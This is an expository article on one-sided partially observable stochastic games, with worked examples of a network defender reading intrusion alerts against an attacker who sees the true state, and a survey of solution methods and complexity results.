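# One-sided partially observable stochastic games as a model of attack and defence

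## Background: repeated contests with a hidden state

A one-sided partially observable stochastic game is a mathematical model of a long contest between two opponents, one of whom sees the whole situation while the other has only imperfect signals. In the usual example, from computer security, a defender watches a network through an intrusion detection system, software that raises an alert when traffic looks suspicious. Ordinary users set off alerts too, and a careful intruder may set off very few. The intruder chooses when to break in and when to leave. The defender has to decide from the alerts alone when to cut connections or reset passwords, measures that needlessly disrupt ordinary users if nobody has broken in.

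*CSLE* (2026), which describes a research platform for automated security management, includes a contest of this kind. At each time step, the defender sees a weighted sum of that step's alerts and either continues or uses one of a limited number of "stop" actions. A stop may not end an intrusion immediately, but each one raises the chance that the intrusion ends at a later step. The attacker sees the state of the game and the defender's observations and past actions. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's.

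Game theorists use such a model to find the largest expected total reward the defender can guarantee, whatever the attacker does, and the rule for turning signals into actions that secures it. This worst-case guarantee does not predict what a typical intruder will do. A single-round contest in which only the opponent's current choice is hidden helps show where the guarantee comes from.

### One round: matrix games

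Suppose the defender can watch one of two servers and the attacker can attack one of them. An attack on an unwatched customer database costs the defender 6, an attack on an unwatched web server costs 2, and an attack on a watched server achieves nothing. The defender's rewards are then:

| | Attack the database | Attack the web server |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the database | 0 | −2 |
| Watch the web server | −6 | 0 |

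This is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. It is also a matrix game, because a single table of numbers describes it completely.

A defender who always watches the database loses 2 to an attacker who knows this, and one who always watches the web server loses 6. If the attacker had to commit first and the defender knew the target, the defender would lose nothing. So with fixed choices the defender's payoff lies between −2 and 0, depending on which player correctly predicts the other's choice.

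Randomising closes the gap. Let the defender watch the database with probability $p$. An attack on the database then yields $-6(1-p)$ on average and an attack on the web server yields $-2p$. The attacker will pick the lower of these, so the defender wants the lower one to be as high as possible, which happens where the two are equal: $p = 3/4$, for an average of −1.5. The attacker can do the same sum. By attacking the database with probability 1/4, the attacker holds the defender to −1.5 whichever server the defender watches. (The attacker goes mostly for the less valuable target, because the defender mostly guards the other one.)

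Game theorists call such a randomised choice a mixed strategy. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees always meet in this way. Writing $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ for the mixed strategies of defender and attacker and $u$ for the defender's expected reward, the minimax theorem is

$$\max_{\sigma_1}\min_{\sigma_2} u(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)=\min_{\sigma_2}\max_{\sigma_1} u(\sigma_1,\sigma_2).$$

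The common number is the value of the game, here −1.5. A pair of strategies that attains it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning each strategy is a best response to the other. The defender could publish the probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 and still lose no more than 1.5 on average, as long as the outcome of each random draw stays secret.

For larger tables, a linear program solves the game by choosing the defender's probabilities to maximise a number $V$, subject to $V$ being no greater than the defender's expected reward against each single attacker action. Checking single actions is enough because, against a fixed mixed strategy, some single action always does at least as well for the attacker as any mixture.

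### Many rounds: Shapley's stochastic games

Real attackers come back, so a model of attack and defence should cover repeated contests. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games, which extend matrix games to contests with many stages and a state that changes as the players act. At each stage, both players see the state $s$ and act at the same time. The defender then receives a reward $R(s,a_1,a_2)$ that depends on the state and both actions, and the game moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)$. The defender maximises the expected value of $r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots$, where $r_t$ is the reward at stage $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, scales down later rewards. One can read $\gamma$ as impatience, or as the chance that the contest goes on for another stage.

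Shapley showed that such a game has a value from every state, and that the players need only look at the current state to play optimally. The values satisfy

$$V(s)=\max_{\sigma_1}\min_{\sigma_2}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[R(s,a_1,a_2)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)\,V(s')\Big].$$

Each state has its own matrix game, whose entries are the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The unknown values appear on both sides of the equation, but value iteration can find them by starting from any guess and recomputing repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to the true values.

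Suppose the two-server contest ends when an attack succeeds and repeats when one fails, with $\gamma=0.9$. The two zeros in the table become $0.9v$, where $v$ is the value of the game. Starting from a guess of zero, value iteration gives −1.5, then −1.92, then −1.98, and settles at about −1.99. At equilibrium, the defender watches the database about 95% of the time, up from 75% in the single-stage game. An attacker who fails can try again, so guarding the web server mostly postpones a loss of 2 while exposing the database to a loss of 6.

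### A hidden state: POMDPs

Both players in Shapley's game know the state, but a defender reading alerts does not. The standard model of a hidden state, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), has no opponent. A single decision-maker acts on a changing situation and at each stage receives an observation that is only statistically related to the state. Karl Johan Åström studied such problems in 1965, and Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik developed the theory further in the 1970s.

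The central concept is the belief, a probability distribution over states. Suppose the defender thinks there is a 10% chance that an intruder is inside the network, and that an alert occurs in 80% of stages with an intruder and in 20% of stages without one. After one alert, Bayes' rule raises this probability to $0.08/(0.08+0.18)$, or about 31%. If no intruder arrives or leaves in the meantime, a second alert raises it to 64%. When the state can also change, the new belief in a state $s'$ after action $a$ and observation $o$ is proportional to $\sum_s b(s)\,T(o,s'\mid s,a)$. Here $b$ is the old belief, and $T$ now gives the joint probability of the observation and the next state.

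The belief preserves everything in the past that matters for the future, so the decision-maker can forget the individual alerts and treat the belief as a fully visible state. Exact solution is slow because there are infinitely many beliefs, so practical algorithms improve their estimate of the value only at selected ones. In *Scalable Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games with Limited Partial Observability*, a doctoral thesis from the Czech Technical University in Prague, Horák credits the success of these algorithms to the fact that, in POMDPs, a belief is a compact summary and the decision-maker can predict which beliefs will come next, because nobody else influences the state.

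The second feature no longer holds when there is an opponent. If an intruder chooses when to enter, the initial 10% depends on the intruder's strategy rather than on the environment alone, and that strategy may depend on how the defender is likely to respond to alerts.

### Two players, both partly in the dark

In a general partially observable stochastic game (POSG), the state is hidden from both players. The zero-sum version consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations for each player, a starting distribution over states that both players know, rewards $R(s,a_1,a_2)$, and probabilities $T(o_1,o_2,s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)$ for the next state and each player's private observation. The players do not see their rewards during play, since a reward could reveal the state. Each player chooses actions based on their own past actions and observations, and a strategy assigns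 probabilities to actions after every such history.

With discounting, such a game still has a value. Horák proves this by ending the game after $H$ stages. The shortened game is finite, so it has a value and optimal strategies, and the omitted stages can change the total by at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest absolute reward. With rewards between −6 and 0 and $\gamma=0.9$, the stages after the first 100 change the total by less than 0.002. As $H$ grows, the total the defender can guarantee and the total the attacker can enforce converge to the same number.

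The proof also suggests solving a long enough finite game as a method, but that game can be enormous. A player with two actions and two possible observations has four possible experiences per stage, which makes nearly $10^{14}$ distinct histories to plan for over 24 stages. Horák points out that this is about the number of decision points in heads-up limit Texas hold'em poker, which took 900 core-years to solve. The number of complete strategies grows even faster. A plan that names one action for each sequence of two-valued observations has 15 decision points over four stages, so there are 32,768 such plans, and over five stages there are about two billion. An early general algorithm, which Eric Hansen, Daniel Bernstein and Shlomo Zilberstein published in 2004, builds up such plans and discards the useless ones. By Horák's account, it can handle only about four stages, even in very small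 games.

In a POMDP, the player can track a belief instead of a long history, but that belief is not enough here. For example, an intruder who cannot see the alerts has to judge how suspicious the defender has become before deciding whether it is safe to move, so the intruder needs a belief about the defender's belief. To interpret a quiet night, the defender in turn has to consider how suspicious the intruder thinks the defender is. Each layer of beliefs requires another, which the literature calls the problem of nested beliefs.

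*Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information* (Guan, Shames and Summers, 2026) studies a family of games with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, including a pursuit between two spacecraft. Strategies are computed by letting the players take turns finding a best response to each other. If player 2 does nothing, player 1 needs only an estimate of the state. Player 2's best response then requires an estimate of the state and an estimate of player 1's estimate, and each later turn increases the memory required. In the numerical runs, the value of the game nevertheless settled after a few turns. This gives some reason to hope that deep layers of estimates about estimates matter little in practice, though the evidence comes from linear strategies in one mathematically convenient family of games.

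An exact treatment has to track the histories themselves. Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues (2025), in *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs*, converted the general finite-horizon game into a stochastic game of Shapley's kind without changing its value or its equilibria. A state of the converted game is a distribution over the hidden state and both players' complete private histories, and an action is a rule for responding to every history. Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs*, then split each simultaneous choice into two successive ones in the calculation, while the actual play stays simultaneous. This reduced the complexity of one update from exponential to polynomial, which is progress on a problem they describe as long regarded as one of the hardest in algorithmic game theory. But the distributions still range over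 histories, whose number multiplies with every stage, and the methods need a fixed last stage.

One-sided information removes most of the need for the players to guess at each other's beliefs. An attacker who has seen every alert and every defensive action knows what the defender has seen, and is uncertain only about the defender's next move. The defender therefore has no other uncertainty of the attacker's to consider, and a probability distribution over states is enough to represent the defender's beliefs.

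### How hard the general problem is

Complexity theory makes this difficulty more precise, usually by asking whether some strategy has a positive expected total, given a full description of the game. For a single decision-maker who sees the state, a computer can answer in polynomial time. If the state is hidden and the horizon finite, the question is PSPACE-complete, or as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. For two or more cooperating agents with private observations, it is NEXP-complete, or as hard as any problem for which a computer can check a guessed solution in exponential time. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that this last result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without the unproved assumptions that such claims often need.

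The problem becomes harder when teams compete. In *Competition adds complexity*, Goldsmith and Mundhenk asked whether one team has strategies that give all its members a positive expected total reward no matter what a rival team does. They proved this question complete for NEXP^NP, the class of problems that a computer could solve by guessing and checking in exponential time if it could also look up the answers to NP problems in one step. The theorem covers only two teams of at least two agents each, a finite horizon and strategies without randomisation, although Horák cites it as a result about POSGs in general. Goldsmith and Mundhenk left the case of one player against one player open.

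The proof needs teams because it turns the game into a test about an enormous tiling puzzle. Two teammates must each name the tile at one position, without knowing which position the other has been given. They can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they share a correct solution of the whole puzzle. Allen (2015), in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, explains that the argument fails for a lone player, who hears both questions and can invent two tiles that fit. Allen also proved NEXP^NP-completeness for teams of any size, but under a different notion of winning, in which a side need only do well when its opponents do well too. That result does not settle the zero-sum case, because it covers games in which both sides can gain at once.

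A better bound holds for one defender against one attacker when both can randomise. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) cites a 1994 result by Daphne Koller and colleagues that a linear program solves a zero-sum game in time polynomial in the size of its game tree. The tree of a finite-horizon POSG is exponentially large, so solving it this way takes exponential time. That is infeasible for long contests, but it is no worse than NEXP, and therefore no worse than NEXP^NP.

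With an infinite horizon, it is undecidable whether a strategy in a POMDP can exceed a given total, even with discounting. The same holds for every class of games that includes POMDPs, such as one-sided POSGs, because a POMDP is a POSG whose opponent has only one action. Discounting does make approximation possible, since the cut-off argument above gives the value to within any chosen margin. Work on these games therefore aims at strategies that are optimal to within some small $\varepsilon$.

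Some questions remain intractable even when the opponent is fully informed. *The Complexity of Partial-observation Stochastic Parity Games With Finite-memory Strategies* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2014) studies games in which player 1 sees partially and player 2 sees perfectly. Winning depends on what happens infinitely often instead of on a discounted sum. In these games, it is undecidable whether player 1 can win with probability 1, but the question becomes decidable in exponential time if player 1 may use only finite memory.

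### Where the one-sided model comes from

Games that give one side all the information were studied long before they were applied to network security. In the 1960s Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler analysed repeated games in which only one player knows which of several matrix games the two are playing. Later work let the hidden situation change. *The value of Repeated Games with an informed controller* (2008) treats games in which the informed player can deduce both the state and the opponent's signal, and the uninformed player's actions affect neither the next state nor that signal. The second condition would be a poor fit for a defender trying to interrupt an intrusion. In a 2003 chapter on stochastic games with incomplete information, Sorin gave a recursive formula like Shapley's, with beliefs in place of states. The value at a belief comes from one stage's reward plus the discounted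 value at the belief that follows. The informed player is the maximiser in that chapter. With the signs converted, the attacker has an optimal strategy that depends only on the true state and the defender's current belief.

Engineers studied similar games as pursuit problems. Guan, Shames and Summers (2026), in *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information*, trace pursuit-evasion games with one poorly informed player back to the 1960s. In some later models, the players moved in turn, so the informed player saw the opponent's current move before replying. Horák and Bošanský (2016), in *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games*, give an example with three positions in which an evader who sees each move first always steps to an empty position and is never caught. If both players instead move at once and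 the pursuer picks a position at random, the pursuer catches the evader in the first round with probability 1/3. Meanwhile, researchers studying security patrols had adopted the same asymmetry by assuming that an attacker can observe where the guards go.

These were separate models with separate solution methods. In *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2017), Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček presented the first algorithm guaranteed to approximate optimal strategies in one-sided games of any kind. They tested it on pursuit, patrolling and search problems, some with more than 4,000 states.

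## The model: what each side sees, and when

The 2017 algorithm accepts any game that fits a single definition. Horák writes a one-sided POSG as a list of seven objects,

$$G=(S,A_1,A_2,O,T,R,\gamma),$$

and adds an initial belief $b^{\text{init}}$, the distribution from which chance draws the first state.

- $S$ is a finite set of states.
- $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the finite sets of actions open to the defender and the attacker.
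- $O$ is a finite set of observations for the defender. The attacker needs no such set, because they see everything that happens anyway.
- $T(o,s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)$ is the probability that the defender observes $o$ and the game moves to state $s'$ when the players choose $a_1$ and $a_2$ in state $s$.
- $R(s,a_1,a_2)$ is the defender's reward. The attacker's reward is its negative.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, strictly between 0 and 1.

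Both players know all of this before play begins, including $b^{\text{init}}$, so the defender is uncertain only about how the play is going. In practice, someone has to estimate $T$ and $R$, and the definition does not account for errors in those estimates.

In an invented example, a network is either clean or compromised. At each stage, the defender continues as normal or resets all passwords, and the attacker waits or strikes. Striking a clean network breaks into it, and striking a compromised one steals data. A reset leaves the network clean whatever the attacker does.

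| State | Defender | Attacker | Reward | Next state | Chance of an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Continue | Wait | 0 | Clean | 20% |
| Clean | Continue | Strike | 0 | Intruded | 80% |
| Intruded | Continue | Wait | 0 | Intruded | 20% |
| Intruded | Continue | Strike | −5 | Intruded | 80% |
| Either | Reset | Wait | −1 | Clean | 20% |
| Either | Reset | Strike | −1 | Clean | 80% |

The second row, for example, means that $T(\text{alert},\text{intruded}\mid\text{clean},\text{continue},\text{strike})=0.8$ and $T(\text{quiet},\text{intruded}\mid\text{clean},\text{continue},\text{strike})=0.2$. Alerts in this network depend on the attacker's action, not on the state, so an intruder who lies low looks the same to the defender as an empty network.

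*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) uses separate functions for the next state and the observation, and allows a fixed last stage. Multiplying the two functions gives a joint probability like Horák's $T$, so the difference is mostly notation.

### One stage, step by step

Each stage runs in the same order:

1. The attacker sees the current state $s$. The defender does not.
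2. The defender chooses $a_1$ and the attacker chooses $a_2$, each without knowing the other's choice.
3. The defender earns $R(s,a_1,a_2)$ but does not see the amount.
4. Chance draws an observation $o$ and a next state $s'$ from $T$.
5. The defender sees $o$. The attacker sees $o$ and $a_1$ and, as the next stage begins, $s'$.

Suppose the network is clean, the attacker strikes and the defender continues. The defender earns 0, the network becomes intruded and an alert sounds. The attacker now knows that the break-in worked, that the defender continued and that the defender saw an alert. The defender knows only that it continued and then saw an alert, which also happens in one out of five stages when the attacker waits.

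The attacker can work out the reward in the third step from the state and the two actions, but the defender cannot. A defender who saw a loss of 5 would know that somebody inside was stealing data. If a real defender would notice the theft, the modeller should add it to the defender's observations.

The players choose "at the same time" if each acts without knowing the other's current action. The defender may act an hour before the attacker, as long as the attacker cannot find out what the defender did until after acting.

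### Histories and strategies

After $t$ stages, the defender remembers the history $\omega_t$ and the attacker remembers the longer history $h_t$:

$$\omega_t=(a_1^{1},o^{1},\dots,a_1^{t},o^{t}),$$

$$h_t=(s^{1},a_1^{1},a_2^{1},o^{1},\dots,s^{t},a_1^{t},a_2^{t},o^{t},s^{t+1}).$$

In the example, the defender's history after two stages might be "continue, alert, continue, quiet". The attacker's history of the same two stages might be "clean, continue, strike, alert, intruded, continue, wait, quiet, intruded".

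The two players' strategies are therefore functions of different histories:

$$\sigma_1:(A_1O)^*\to\Delta(A_1),\qquad \sigma_2:(SA_1A_2O)^*S\to\Delta(A_2).$$

The star means any finite number of repetitions, including none, and $\Delta(X)$ is the set of probability distributions over $X$. Because the defender has limited information, $\sigma_1$ must give the same distribution over actions in any two situations that look alike to the defender. The attacker's strategy can be far more detailed. After three stages of the small network game, the defender has 64 possible sequences to plan for and the attacker has 8,192, although the rules make many of those impossible.

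Once both strategies are fixed, every history has a definite probability:

$$\Pr(h_t)=b^{\text{init}}(s^1)\prod_{k=1}^{t}\sigma_1(a_1^k\mid\omega_{k-1})\,\sigma_2(a_2^k\mid h_{k-1})\,T(o^k,s^{k+1}\mid s^k,a_1^k,a_2^k).$$

The expected discounted total that the players compete over is an average under these probabilities.

In a single stage, the defender's strategy is one distribution $\pi_1$ over $A_1$, while the attacker's is a separate distribution $\pi_2(\cdot\mid s)$ for each state $s$. For example, the attacker might strike 30% of the time when the network is clean and 60% of the time when it is already inside.

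These strategies make a fresh random draw at every stage. Bovy and colleagues distinguish them from a second kind, in which the player randomly draws a complete deterministic plan before the game begins and then follows it. Drawing a plan in advance gives the defender no extra secrecy, because the attacker sees each defensive action after it is taken and can rule out every plan that would have chosen differently. The remaining plans imply a probability for each possible next action, and a defender who draws afresh at each stage can use the same probabilities. Kuhn's theorem establishes that the two kinds of randomising are equivalent in games with a fixed last stage and players who forget nothing.

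The attacker is therefore unsure only about the defender's current action, as *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) points out. A worst-case analysis assumes that the attacker also knows the defender's strategy, and so knows the probability of each action but not which one the defender draws.

### Why beliefs about beliefs disappear

Delete the states and the attacker's own actions from $h_t$, and what remains is $\omega_t$. The attacker can therefore repeat any calculation that the defender makes. If two alerts have raised the defender's suspicion of an intruder to 64%, the attacker knows that the figure is 64%. (This supposes that both of them have the same attacker strategy in mind when they interpret the alerts, which is a separate difficulty.)

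The chain of nested beliefs therefore stops almost immediately. The defender has a belief $b$ over states, and the attacker knows both the state and $b$. The defender knows that the attacker knows both, so asking what the attacker thinks the defender thinks only leads back to $b$. Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2020) chose this class of games largely for that reason in *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*.

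One-sided games differ considerably from games in which both players receive private signals. *A Tauberian theorem for nonexpansive operators and applications to zero-sum stochastic games* (2015) cites a result by Mertens, Sorin and Zamir that every such two-sided game has an equivalent in which nothing is hidden. The states of that equivalent game, however, are infinite hierarchies of beliefs about beliefs.

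The defender's beliefs are simpler to model when the attacker always knows the state than when the attacker merely knows more than the defender. Gensbittel, Oliu-Barton and Venel (2013), in *Existence of the uniform value in repeated games*, study games in which one player is better informed than the other but may still be unsure of the state. Their analysis has to track second-order beliefs, meaning the less informed player's beliefs about what the better informed player believes. For example, if an intruder sees every alert but cannot tell whether a server is real or a decoy, the defender has to weigh the possibilities that the intruder might be 90% sure, or 40% sure, that it is real. If the attacker always knows the state, each of the attacker's possible beliefs is a certainty about one state, so one level of belief is enough because a distribution over those beliefs is just a distribution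 over states.

Since both players know $\omega_t$, they also always agree on the defender's history of actions and observations. Horák uses this to divide the game into subgames, one for each combination of defender action and observation. A defender who has just continued and seen an alert can plan the rest of the game without considering what would have followed a reset and a quiet stage.

The attacker's long history is also mostly unnecessary. *Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2019) proves that when one player has complete information, there is an equilibrium in which that player relies on the belief both sides can compute from their shared information, instead of the full record of play.

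### Changing one assumption at a time

If the attacker has only one possible action, the model becomes a POMDP, with no opponent. If the attacker can influence the game only once, the model lies between a POMDP and the full game, in which the attacker can respond at every stage. Bovy and colleagues study a decision-maker who faces several possible POMDPs, for instance because experts on an endangered bird disagree about how its population behaves, and who wants the strategy with the best worst case. They turn this into a one-sided POSG by adding an opening stage in which an opponent picks the starting state, which can include a label for which expert is right. After that, the opponent's actions have no effect. The extra stage delays every reward by one stage, so they divide the rewards by $\gamma$ to compensate. They also give the decision-maker only one possible action in the opening stage,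 because a choice there could serve as an extra coin flip to guide later decisions.

**Both players see the state.** If the first state is known and each observation identifies the new state, the defender always knows the current state, and the game is essentially one of Shapley's stochastic games. In the usual definition of those games, each player also sees the other's past actions. This does not change the value, because optimal play depends only on the current state.

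**The defender sees the attacker's past actions.** In *The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Zheng, Jung and Lin (2021) make both players' actions public at the end of each stage, arguing that a defender may have tools that detect what the attacker did. Horák considers observable actions a poor fit for security, where attackers do not announce their moves. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the one-sided POSG can represent any degree of detection. The modeller always includes $a_2$ in the observation if detection is perfect, and only some of the time if it is patchy.

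In Zheng and colleagues' game, the defender moves first, but the attacker doesn't see that move until after replying. The choices are therefore simultaneous in terms of information, although Zheng and colleagues call the game turn-based. The attacker does know the probabilities in the defender's strategy in advance, which Zheng and colleagues justify by supposing that the attacker has watched the defender for a long time. In a zero-sum game, this knowledge does not reduce what the defender can guarantee, for the same reason that the defender in the two-server game could safely publish the probabilities 3/4 and 1/4.

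**The attacker sees the defender's current action.** This change does affect the guarantee. Consider the last stage of a game, with belief $b$. If the draw stays hidden, the defender can guarantee

$$\max_{\pi_1}\sum_s b(s)\min_{a_2}\sum_{a_1}\pi_1(a_1)R(s,a_1,a_2).$$

If the attacker sees $a_1$ before replying, the guarantee falls to

$$\max_{a_1}\sum_s b(s)\min_{a_2}R(s,a_1,a_2),$$

or stays the same in games where randomising would not have helped. In the two-server game, it falls from −1.5 to −2, the most that a fixed choice can secure. The secrecy of a single random draw is worth 0.5 there. Horák and Bošanský attribute a pursuit model of this type to McEneaney (2004), who considered only strategies without randomisation. They object that an evader with this advantage can often avoid capture forever.

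Economists use the label "Stackelberg" for games where one side commits first, so it covers both of the last two cases. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), the defender protects some nodes of a network against an intruder whose location is unknown. In the paper's Stackelberg scenario, the intruder's reconnaissance reveals exactly which nodes are protected before the intruder moves on. In another scenario, the intruder learns only how often the defender makes each choice, which is closer to what Zheng and colleagues assume. Which of these is realistic probably depends on how long a defensive measure stays in place, since an intruder has time to discover a firewall rule that lasts a week but not a check that lasts a second.

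### Does the definition fit real cases?

Patrolling and pursuit games fit the model well. In a patrolling game, a guard moves between targets while an attacker watches and picks a moment to strike. The state contains the guard's position and the progress of any attack. In the pursuit games of Horák and Bošanský, a team of pursuers and an evader move simultaneously along the edges of a graph, and catching the evader in round $\tau$ earns the pursuers $\gamma^\tau$. The evader knows where every pursuer is but not where they will go next. In both cases the defender knows the part of the state that gives their own side's positions. The definition allows this because the defender's belief can assign zero probability to every state in which those positions are wrong.

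Horák also gives the board game Scotland Yard as an example. A team of detectives chases a fugitive around a map of London, and the fugitive can see all the pieces while the detectives usually cannot see the fugitive. The detectives share what they know, so they count as one player. The information matches the model, but the timing does not, because the two sides take turns. Treating each turn as a stage in which the waiting side has only one action fixes this. The fugitive still sees where the detectives went before choosing where to go next, because their positions are part of the new state.

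#### An attacker who blocks sensors

In *Synthesizing Attack-Aware Control and Active Sensing Strategies Under Reactive Sensor Attacks*, Udupa, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022) consider a drone that must reach a flag before its battery runs out. A randomly moving cloud can stop the drone, and a network of sensors helps locate it. At each step, the defender picks a movement and a set of sensors to query. The attacker sees both choices and the new state, then jams some of the sensors. The defender knows which ones the attacker jammed.

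Each sensor reports whether the true state lies in the area it covers. Suppose there are four cells, one sensor covers cells 1 and 2, another covers cells 2 and 3, and the cloud is in cell 2. With both sensors working, the defender can locate the cloud exactly. If the attacker jams the second sensor, the defender knows only that the cloud is in cell 1 or 2. Jamming blocks a sensor's report without falsifying it, so the defender's list of possible states always includes the true one.

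Udupa and colleagues present this as a new class of games because the players jointly determine what the defender observes. That feature alone would not require a new class, since $T$ already lets the observation depend on both actions. The more important differences are in timing and goal. The attacker replies to an action already taken, and the defender wants to reach the flag with probability 1 rather than maximise a discounted total. For that goal, the defender needs to know only which states are possible, not how likely each one is.

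Udupa and colleagues avoid nested beliefs by building a larger game whose states pair the true state with the defender's list, which the attacker can always compute. Deciding whether the defender has a strategy that succeeds with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete, so it can take exponential time. In this classification, the problem is no harder than the same question when the attacker cannot affect what the defender observes. The strategies the method finds are randomised, even though the attacker sees every action before replying. Randomising can help because the attacker must choose what to jam now without knowing the defender's next action.

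#### An attacker who writes the observations

In a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), the defender acts on a reported state. The attacker, who knows the true state, chooses the report from a permitted set of false states. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) convert this problem into a one-sided POSG in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*.

The adversary moves first and the agent responds to the report, so each step becomes two stages. The adversary chooses a report in the first stage and the agent acts in the second, with the other player limited to a dummy action each time. Each stage has a discount factor of $\sqrt{\gamma}$, so that the two together discount by $\gamma$. An original factor of 0.81, for example, becomes 0.9 per stage. Rewards arrive in the second stage, and dividing them by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ restores the original total. The conversion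 needs a small extension of Horák's definition, because the available actions now depend on the state. The agent learns nothing from this dependence, because it already knows which stage it is in.

Earlier work on this problem mostly assumed that the agent responds only to the latest report. An example from Kaplowitz and colleagues shows why memory can help. Two states have opposite rewards, and the adversary can make either look like the other. A third state, which the adversary cannot disguise, always leads to the first. An agent that remembers it was just in the third state knows it is now in the first, whatever the report says.

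Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that in some of these problems no strategy is optimal from every starting state, even if the agent remembers everything. Their algorithm therefore computes a strategy for one given initial belief, and a different initial belief can require a different strategy.

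## Why assume an attacker who knows everything the defender knows

The one-sided model assumes that every attacker knows the true state, the defender's past actions and the contents of the defender's alert log, although few intruders can read that log. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons for this assumption: some attackers are insiders who have such access, defenders generally do not know what information an attacker has, and the assumption makes the game easier to solve.

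For an outsider, the assumption is more plausible for some kinds of knowledge than for others. In Hammar and colleagues' game, the state is the number of servers the attacker controls, which most attackers would know. An intruder would also notice many defensive actions, such as a password reset, though probably not a quiet increase in logging. It is harder to justify assuming that an outsider knows the alerts. An outsider can test an attack against a copy of the detection software, but ordinary users set off alerts too, and only someone with access to the log can see those.

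Horák's main reason for this assumption is that the defender does not know what has leaked. His motivating case is the "advanced persistent threat", a well-funded and often state-sponsored group that stays inside a network for a long time. In some known cases, the victim noticed nothing for several years. A defender who missed the intrusion can hardly know what the intruder read.

The assumption also makes the game easier to solve, because the defender no longer needs beliefs about the attacker's beliefs. This computational advantage has no bearing on what attackers actually know, so the model could still be wrong about that. The argument for accepting the simplification is that, if it is wrong, it errs on the safe side.

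### A floor on the defender's reward

The strategy of any attacker who knows less than the model assumes, such as one who never sees the alerts, is a rule that turns what they do see into probabilities of actions. A fully informed attacker sees the same things and more, so they could follow the same rule and ignore the rest. If the weaker attacker's information is noisy, like a scan that gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, the informed attacker can imitate the noise with private random draws. The weaker attacker's strategies $\Sigma_2^{\text{weak}}$ are therefore, in effect, a subset of the informed attacker's strategies $\Sigma_2$.

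The defender's expected reward $u$ depends on what the two players do and not on what the attacker knew while doing it. The worst result over a smaller set of strategies cannot be lower than the worst result over a larger one, so for every defender strategy $\sigma_1$,

$$\min_{\sigma_2\in\Sigma_2^{\text{weak}}}u(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)\ \ge\ \min_{\sigma_2\in\Sigma_2}u(\sigma_1,\sigma_2).$$

If a strategy guarantees the defender $V$ against the informed attacker, it guarantees at least $V$ against the weaker one.

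The inequality concerns only the defender's rewards, so the lower bound holds even if the attacker has a goal other than the defender's loss. The players' opposed payoffs explain why the defender should expect an informed attacker to push the reward down to $V$.

The guarantee is a lower bound on the defender's average result. A single contest can go much worse, because chance and both players' random draws affect it. The argument also does not show that the strategy is the best one against a weaker attacker, as a variant of the two-server game illustrates. As before, the defender loses 6 from an attack on an unwatched database and 2 from an attack on an unwatched web server. In this variant, only one of the servers has a flaw that an attack can exploit. Each is equally likely to be the flawed one, and the defender does not know which it is.

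An attacker who knows which server is flawed will always attack it. If the defender watches the database with probability $p$, the average loss is $\tfrac12\cdot 6(1-p)+\tfrac12\cdot 2p=3-2p$, so the defender should always watch the database, for an average loss of 1. An attacker who does not know which server is flawed has to guess. The defender then loses $3(1-p)$ on average if the attacker picks the database and $p$ if the attacker picks the web server, so the defender does best with $p=3/4$, for an average loss of 0.75.

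| Defender's strategy | Attacker knows which server is flawed | Attacker does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Always watch the database | −1 | −1 |
| Watch the database 75% of the time | −1.5 | −0.75 |

Each entry is the defender's expected reward when the attacker replies as well as their knowledge allows. The cautious strategy's expected reward is never below −1. Compared with the other strategy, it yields 0.25 less if the attacker is ignorant and 0.5 more if the attacker is informed. A defender who can estimate the probability of a leak would therefore do better with the other strategy whenever that probability is below one third. The worst-case analysis does not use this probability, so it suits a defender who has no basis for estimating it but wastes information when the defender has one.

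### Which attackers the floor covers

Hammar and Stadler (2022) write in *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* that the defender needs strategies "effective against any attacker", including attackers with inside information about the monitoring. The argument supports a slightly narrower claim, because it covers only attackers whose knowledge and actions are included in the model.

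An attacker can know less than the model assumes in most respects but more in one. Suppose an intruder cannot read the alerts but can see which server the defender is watching right now. The model keeps the defender's current action secret, so it does not include all of this intruder's strategies. As in the original two-server game, seeing the current action can lower the defender's guarantee. The same problem arises if the attacker has a technique that the modeller left out of $A_2$.

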